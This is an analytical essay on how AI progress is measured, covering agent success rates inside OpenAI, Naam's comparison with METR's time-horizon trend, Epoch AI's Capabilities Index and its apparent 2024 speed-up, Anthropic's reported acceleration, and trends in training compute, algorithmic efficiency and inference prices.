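The strictest standard is whether an agent completes the work that people actually give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents do so for the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate of success without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

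No ready-made test exists for most of this work. For an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out those that remained uncertain. If unclear outcomes are more often failures, leaving them out makes the success rates too high. Human help also matters a great deal, since people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not match.

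The results also depend on the mix of tasks. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and agents did not improve, raising the share of monitoring tasks from zero to 39% would still lift the overall success rate from 25% to 46%.

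There is some evidence of such a shift in OpenAI's September report, which found that monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown most since January. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the higher success rates.

A shift towards harder tasks would have the opposite effect. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the share who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. If OpenAI's researchers also chose harder tasks within each range of task lengths, their success rates understate the improvement. Nobody outside the company can tell which shift was larger.

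### Naam's comparison with the METR trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts drawn from METR's chart. He compares two estimates of the 80% horizon. One comes from those data, and the other converts a model's score on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, into a METR-style horizon. Naam had made a sceptical case about self-improving AI two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

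For the models that the companies' staff used, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the frontier horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also claims that the gap is widening every month.

Naam doesn't fault METR or the forecasters, who had no internal data when they built their models. The proposed explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can score, so they leave out much of the mess of real work.

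### How large the gap is

The estimate of 26.7 hours is the weakest part of the comparison because it assumes that the relation between ECI scores and horizons among earlier models still holds at the frontier. METR's published suite can't confirm this above 16 hours. Naam's addendum takes up three objections, including that the ECI may not be the best measure.

METR's own 80% horizons provide a check that doesn't depend on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. If horizons doubled every 89 to 131 days from there, they would have reached 3.5 to 5.9 hours by September, or 18 to 30 times the horizon inside OpenAI. This range may be too low, since Claude Mythos Preview went well beyond Opus 4.6 in April. Still, it is much closer to the ratio of 33 than to 133, so the comparison based on the models in use is more believable.

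Choosing 80% rather than 50% success also makes the gap larger. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a rough 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. At 131 days per doubling, METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would have grown from 11.3 hours in June to about 20 hours by mid-October, nine times the internal horizon.

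Part of the remaining gap may come from the human times, since contractors new to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI estimated times for an experienced insider, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam would then be right that a long METR horizon is a poor guide to what agents can do for a company's own researchers, but much of the mismatch would come from basing the human times on people with different levels of experience.

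Naam also objects in the addendum that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an unworkable idea work. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, but people at work can't always recognise them in advance. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero however good the agent is.

The table shows how this changes horizons calculated from OpenAI's success rates. The second and third rows assume that a fixed share of tasks is impossible and give the horizon for the rest.

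| Assumption | 50% horizon, March → October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March → October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks possible | 51 min → 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months | 13 → 16 min | 19 months |
| 10% impossible | 1 h → 3 h | 4.4 months | 15 → 26 min | 9 months |
| 20% impossible | 1 h 12 min → 4 h 8 min | 3.9 months | 19 → 44 min | 6 months |
| All possible, same steepness in both months | 37 min → 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months | 7 → 28 min | 3.5 months |

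If every task is possible, the October 80% horizon is 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon on the rest would be 44 minutes, and the gap would shrink by a factor of almost three. One can't tell from OpenAI's success rates how common impossible tasks are, and a fifth may be too high.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on inside access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

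According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, a classification that relied partly on Claude's own rating. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Neither of these public figures is a success rate for tasks of a stated length.

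Anthropic would have to be five doublings ahead, or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling, for its lead to explain a 33-fold gap. A lead that long is hard to believe because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's longest cyber tasks in April. A smaller lead could explain part of the gap.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim about growth rests on weaker evidence than the claim about level. It uses the change in OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, which is only about long enough for one doubling on METR's trend. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to the shape of the success curve. With the same success rates in the table, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon doubled every 19 months if each month's curve has its own steepness, but every 3.5 months if both curves are equally steep.

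At 50% success, the doubling-time estimates are more consistent, ranging from 3.5 to 5.0 months. METR's estimates are 4.3 months for the period since 2023 on its enlarged suite and 3.6 months in its November update. On these figures, agents inside OpenAI improved about as fast as they did on METR's tests. The gap would then be mostly in the level of performance rather than in the rate of improvement, though changes in which tasks researchers delegate could hide faster or slower progress inside OpenAI.

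There is still good reason to expect the gap to widen. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks in November, but these don't yet provide a growth rate. In the interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgment.

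The growth rate matters more than the exact size of the gap when using METR's trend to forecast automation. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings. If the internal 80% horizon doubles every 3.5 months, agents at OpenAI will reach the converted METR horizon of 2026 in about a year and a half. If it doubles every 19 months, they will take about eight years.

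## Saturated benchmarks and combined indices: did progress speed up in 2024?

Most AI benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models' scores are then so close to 100% that the test no longer separates them. Measuring longer trends therefore depends on indices that combine many tests. On Epoch AI's index, the top score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Part of that difference comes from slow progress in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Gregory Lewis suspects that changes in the tests produced some of the rest.

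### Scores near 100%

Progress on a percentage score has to slow down eventually, because the score can't exceed 100%. The usual remedy is to convert a score p into its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. Scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are evenly spaced on this scale, although the gains in percentage points shrink from 23 to 15 to 7.

When Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the news outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is a rise of 6.6 in log-odds. The table shows what the scores in between would have been if the log-odds had risen at a constant rate.

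| Months after launch | Score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 3.5 | 22% | 17 points |
| 7 | 59% | 38 points |
| 10.5 | 89% | 29 points |
| 14 | 98% | 9 points |

Anyone who looked only at the percentages would report an acceleration in the first half and a slowdown at the end, even though the underlying rate did not change.

The conversion only partly solves the problem, because near the ceiling a single question can change the log-odds substantially. On a test with 41 problems, a model that misses one scores 97.6% and has log-odds of 3.7. Missing two lowers the log-odds to 3.0, and missing none makes them infinite. Analysts therefore cap perfect scores. With a cap of 99.9%, a perfect score has log-odds of 6.9, so the last problem adds 3.2, almost half as much as the rise from 5% to 97.6%. With a cap of 99%, it adds only 0.9.

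Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% before it calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model handles the capped scores differently from this simple conversion, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of cap still affects the index.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, estimates how much information a test loses when it saturates. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 determines an AI system's position on the ECI scale to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, 4 points is more than three months of progress.

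### How the ECI joins old tests to new ones

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes every score with one formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's steepness. σ is the same function as in METR's success curves. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark separates similar models well but saturates quickly.

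Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a steepness of 0.2. Model A took only the easy one, model C took only the hard one, and both scored 50%. Their scores can't be compared until a third model, B, takes both tests and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. B's log-odds are 2 and −2. Dividing by 0.2 puts B 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, and C is 20 points more capable than A.

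The whole comparison depends on B. If B had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 88%, C would come out 25 points above A, because small score differences near the ceiling are large differences in log-odds. Estimating the steepness requires at least two models that have taken both tests. If one leads the other by 2 in log-odds on the easy test and by 1 on the hard test, the easy test is twice as steep.

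The real index joins 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Many models have scores on several of them, so no single model has as much influence as B. The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that were far too easy or too hard for them. As with METR's horizons, the fit doesn't use release dates.

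Epoch AI has since changed the statistical method. The new version calculates a range of plausible values for each AI model and reports the average. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that this method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### The breakpoint in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested for a change of pace in ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, it kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates and choosing the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a factor of 1.85.

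Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the two fits using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The model with a breakpoint scored better on both, by 3.4 on BIC. This is moderate evidence, and the penalty was arguably too small, because choosing the best of thousands of dates lets a model fit more noise than adding an ordinary parameter would. Counting the breakpoint as two parameters instead of one would reduce the BIC difference to 0.6.

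Resampling the models gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up, and of March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. One of the 17 points, Gemini 1.5 Pro, seems to have the wrong date. The data list it once, in May 2024, with a score of 132, but Epoch AI's later data separate a May version, at 127, from a September version, at 133. Replacing this point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set the record in June, moves the best breakpoint to mid-May but leaves the two rates at about 8 and 16 points a year.

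### Four measures and four ways to pick the frontier

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extended the question to four measures.

| Measure | Basis | Did it speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | METR's enlarged task suite | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Competition problems, FrontierMath and other math tests | Yes |
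| WeirdML index | Unusual machine learning problems | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to the earlier models and checked how well they predicted the following six months. On the three measures that sped up, two lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

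WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have trained their models less for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are weak evidence that progress sped up on work that a program can't check.

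Any such analysis needs a rule for which models represent the frontier. Epoch AI tried four:

- every model that set a record when it came out;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records;
- the best score available on each day, held constant until the next record;
- the same daily series, with a straight line drawn between records.

The record rule counts each record as one point, so it gives more weight to periods with many releases, while the daily rules weight every day equally. The conclusion held under all four rules, so the choice of rule did not create the speed-up.

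The choice of final model can change the measured rate. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier rose by 14.1 points a year from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Ending with the standard GPT-5.5, released the same day, gives 11.9 points a year. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computation on each answer, and the first one in the data dates from June 2025. Part of the faster rise therefore comes from including models that use more computation only in the later part of the series.

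### The slow year after GPT-4

The best results hardly improved in the year after GPT-4. The table compares only the best result at the start and end of each period, using scores and time horizons from Epoch AI's breakpoint analysis. The time horizons come from METR's original suite.

| Period | ECI points per year | Doubling time of METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13 | 6.5 months |
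| GPT-4 to April 2024 | 1 | 19 months |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | 17 | 3.8 months |

The first row starts with Google's GLaM in December 2021 for the ECI and with GPT-3 in May 2020 for METR. Ending a period at GPT-4 exaggerates the contrast, since GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time. Even so, the rate of 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint is an average of fast growth and a near standstill. The comparison with the years before GPT-4 is less clear, because the 90% interval for GLaM's score runs from 89 to 116, so the early rate could be from 8 to 29 points a year. METR's figures are firmer evidence of a real speed-up, because the horizon doubled faster after the slow year than it had before GPT-4.

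The slow year also explains why the doubling time on METR's original suite falls from 6.4 months to 3.6 when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019. The later start excludes both the fast growth up to GPT-4 and the pause, and begins just before the frontier started advancing again. It is better for forecasting the next year if whatever ended the pause continues, but a forecast for 2035 has to allow for more pauses.

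Starting dates matter just as much when analysts split models by type. Epoch AI's September update gives 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend is based on ten models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Without GPT-4, the trend is 10.8 points a year. Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in the spring and summer of 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. Reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation for the speed-up, although developers may have increased reinforcement learning before they sold anything as a reasoning model.

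### A further speed-up at Anthropic

The same questions apply to a more recent change. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period begins around the 2024 breakpoint, so this speed-up comes on top of the one in 2024.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, 1.9 is too high, because a starting point that is too low makes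 the later rise look steeper.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the growth rate. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump less plausible. Unreleased models are good evidence of Anthropic's current pace if earlier models are included on the same basis. If the earlier points were all public models plotted at their release dates, and the latest was an internal model plotted three months before release, a year of steady progress would look like 15 months' worth, overstating the pace by 25%.

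The exact size of the speedup matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed it. METR's interval includes values above and below two, and the comparison period matters as much as the recent rate. On the ECI, a pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the rate after April 2024 but 3.5 times the rate before. METR considers much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

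Epoch AI's public index gives a partial check. Its September trend for reasoning models predicted a frontier score of 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. That month, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. This score is about five months ahead of the trend, but it is at the upper limit of the interval, so it could still be consistent with the old rate. If Epoch AI's new statistical method changed the scores, part of the gap may come from comparing two versions of the index.

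### Did the tests change instead?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the size of each step comes from the formula. Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark has a logistic curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Other curves could fit the scores about as well while stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another. The data then give a reliable ranking of models but not the size of the gaps between them, which is needed to tell whether progress sped up.

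Lewis thinks the choice of curve is a fairly small problem in practice, since most reasonable curves would give the same broad picture. The larger worry is that developers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

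A hypothetical example shows how this could change the trend. Suppose models' knowledge improves by 6 points every year and their reasoning by 15. An index that weights knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% rises by 7.8 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the index rises by 13.2 points a year. Its growth rate has increased by a factor of 1.7, close to Epoch AI's 1.85, even though neither ability is improving any faster. The ECI isn't a simple weighted average, but a shift in its benchmarks toward reasoning would also make it rise faster.

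METR's suite could have a similar fault. Its longer tasks come from a separate collection from its very short ones, and the frontier moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time of the supposed speed-up. If success on the longer tasks depends more strongly on ability, steady progress would look like a speed-up at that point. The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon would then reflect a shared flaw and add little evidence. WeirdML, a single test with no such transition, showed no speed-up, which fits both Lewis's account and Epoch AI's.

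The best reply is that a fault in the scale should affect more than the leading models. If ECI points were easier to gain above a score of about 127, where the frontier stood in April 2024, weaker models should also improve faster once they pass that score. Models with downloadable weights passed it in July 2024 but did not speed up afterwards. In Epoch AI's September data, the best of them gained about 14 points a year from LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and about 12 a year from then to GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

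This result is evidence against a bend in the scale at that score and, less strongly, against the idea that newer benchmarks inflate the scores of all newer models. The test is rough because developers of open models began far behind and could copy methods that already worked, which may have made their early progress unusually fast. Still, the result fits the view that the leading developers had a slow year while others caught up.

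A bend in METR's trend where two groups of tasks meet, like the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, should affect growth only while models cross it. But horizons continued to double about every four months in 2025, after the frontier had passed that stretch, which suggests that the bend doesn't explain the faster growth. The same argument doesn't work for the ECI, because benchmarks that favour reasoning would keep its trend steep for as long as they remained in the index.

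Forecasters can use the recent rate to predict scores on similar tests in either case. The dispute matters to anyone who treats the ECI as a measure of general ability, and refitting the existing scores could narrow the disagreement. Replacing the logistic curve with other shapes would show whether the 2024 break depends on the formula. Scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model would remove tests designed around its strengths. Fitting a separate steepness for models older and newer than each benchmark would show whether the benchmark separates the newer ones unusually well.

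Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* already recalculates models' scores from benchmarks in a single field, such as mathematics. But it takes each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general index, so it can't test whether those values are distorted.

If the break survived all three refits, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker. If it disappeared with only older benchmarks, the result would be harder to interpret. Older tests are closer to saturation, which hides real gains, and models are more likely to have seen their questions in training, which inflates apparent progress. Attributing the break to the newer benchmarks would first require leaving out scores near 100% and checking for memorised questions.

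## Training compute and algorithmic progress: which models are counted

Some forecasters predict AI capability from the inputs to development, especially training compute. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on test tasks or scoring rules, but its measured growth rate depends on which models an analyst counts. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of 3.3 to 10.9 a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result, vary even more.

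### One quantity, many growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The trend is based on the five largest models at each date.

In 2024, Epoch AI calculated the rate under many rules for which models to count. Its widest group was "notable" models, which are highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, are historically important or have many users.

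| Models counted | Start of period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
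| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 | 5.3 times | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 | 4.9 times | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Meta AI's largest models | July 2015 | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.1 |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | GPT series | 10.9 times | 4.0 to 62.6 |

Language models have the fastest well-measured growth rate because they started small and their developers were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Growth slowed once they caught up around 2020, so extrapolating the rate of 9.5 would have overestimated later growth.

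The estimated growth in frontier training compute since 2010 depends little on how many models are counted as the frontier. Counting anywhere from the top five to the top 20 gives growth of between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. Changing the kind of selection rule has a larger effect. Epoch AI's earlier definition, which picked models well above the average size for their period, gives 3.7 times a year on the same data instead of 5.3.

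AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017, used far more compute than other models of the time, mostly to simulate games. Including them raises the starting point of the trend line from 2018, so later growth looks slower. But Epoch AI's later dataset lists AlphaGo Zero with a tenth of the compute of GNMT, a Google translation system from the year before, so there it isn't an outlier. Epoch AI has presumably revised the estimate or stopped counting the simulations, so even a physical quantity like compute needs a rule for what to include.

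The older estimates vary in the same way. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute had grown 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010, but only 2.3 times a year for large-scale models since 2016. Epoch AI's 2024 study put recent growth at 4 to 5 times a year. Its later dataset of 428 notable models gives 4.7, although the headline figure is 4.4.

A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had a harder choice. Until then, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates, the largest model would have used about 8 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵, between the two.

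### Calculating algorithmic progress

Despite its name, algorithmic progress includes gains from better data as well as from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares the two ways analysts measure it.

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a performance level, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the first model to reach the level used 10²⁵ operations and another used 10²⁴ a year later, the compute required fell tenfold in a year. Usually only a few models qualify, and the result can be absurd. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about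 244 million.

The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. A simple version is

capability = k · log₁₀(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from ten times as much compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by r points a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10^(r/k) a year. Analysts don't observe b directly, so they subtract the improvement they attribute to compute and treat the rest as algorithmic progress.

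This makes the estimate of algorithmic progress very sensitive to k. Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points a year while compute grows fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If k is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute accounts for 7 of the 14 points, and algorithmic progress accounts for the other 7, equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 each year. That multiplier falls to 1.7 if k is 15 and rises to 126 if k is 5.

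The choice of models affects k. As Parker Whitfill has pointed out, developers with better algorithms may also train larger models. A simple fit then attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to compute, so the estimate of k is too high and that of algorithmic progress is too low. If the developers with the least compute have the best algorithms, the errors are reversed. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, this bias could mean that true growth is as much as nine times slower than the best-known estimate.

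### From 3 times a year to 16

That estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

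Estimates from 2025 vary widely, even within one paper. The Epoch AI newsletter lists three from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*: 6 times a year from its main method, 20 from an alternative regression, and 10 from the direct method, whose individual results ranged from 2 to 400. A separate analysis by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives 3 times a year.

In a 2025 analysis, Aaron Scher applied the direct method at many capability levels and found a median rate of 16 times a year, with a rate of 30,000 at one level. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, but the method measures how quickly other developers catch up with a result, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger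 model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The usual calculation leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this distinction. It attributes frontier progress mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers increased efficiency only 7.5-fold. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. Scher's rate is therefore more useful for estimating how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model than for predicting how good next year's best model will be.

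The Epoch AI newsletter's own guess for all stages of training is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures that imply closer rates, with halving times of 8 months for training compute at a fixed performance, 6 months from an overall guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the price of running models. These figures don't confirm one another, because they measure different things.

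### Gains that grow with scale

All these rates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small LSTMs, a standard design for language models before 2017, and small Transformers, the design that replaced them. They compared the compute each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text.

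The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower (better) loss of 2.5. Switching to the Transformer therefore saves proportionally more compute for developers with larger training runs. Most of the other improvements tested saved about the same proportion at every scale, and together they reduced compute by less than a factor of ten.

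This also makes the growth rate depend on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of Transformers with a modern improvement called mixture of experts, trained with increasing amounts of compute. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

The 63% annual growth in the advantage over LSTMs comes entirely from larger training runs, so it would stop if compute stopped growing. If the advantage scales as compute to the power s, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, then 4.1^s = 1.63 and s is about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the advantage 2.2-fold.

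Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to 2023 compute levels and account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, compared with the 22,000-fold gain they take from Ho and colleagues. Two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest LSTM runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a large 2023 model. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

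### Falling prices at a fixed score

The choice of performance level affects measured price trends just as much. Epoch AI chose several scores on six benchmarks, found the cheapest model that reached each score at each date, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price per million tokens. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the score, with a median of 50. When only data from January 2024 onward was included, the median was 200.

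The table shows four thresholds on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices.

| Score to reach | First model to reach it | Price of cheapest model, first → last | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | GPT-4 | $37.50 → $0.12 | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40 times |
| 50% | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 → $0.12 | November 2023 to December 2024 | 47 times |
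| 53% | GPT-4o | $7.50 → $0.12 | May to December 2024 | 870 times |
| 56% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 → $0.18 | June 2024 to February 2025 | 250 times |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 53%, a difference of about six questions, makes the price appear to fall 18 times as fast. Both lines end with Phi 4, a small model that scored exactly 53%, but the line for 53% starts six months later. If Phi 4 had scored one percentage point lower, two slightly later models would have replaced it at the end of that line, and the rate would have been about 150. The standard error of these scores is around 3 points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

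A method that uses more of the data gives slower and steadier rates. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, which also reflects how many tokens a model uses. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When all models were included, it fell almost half as fast. The rate still varied widely with performance level, from a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores to 31 in the highest. To isolate algorithmic progress, they used only models with downloadable weights, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Costs still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

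### Matching the two rates

Forecasters often multiply compute growth by algorithmic progress to get the growth of "effective compute", which they then use to predict capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives compute growth of 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models, and cites a 2024 study for algorithmic progress of 2 to 6 times a year. Multiplying these would give 10 to 30 times a year.

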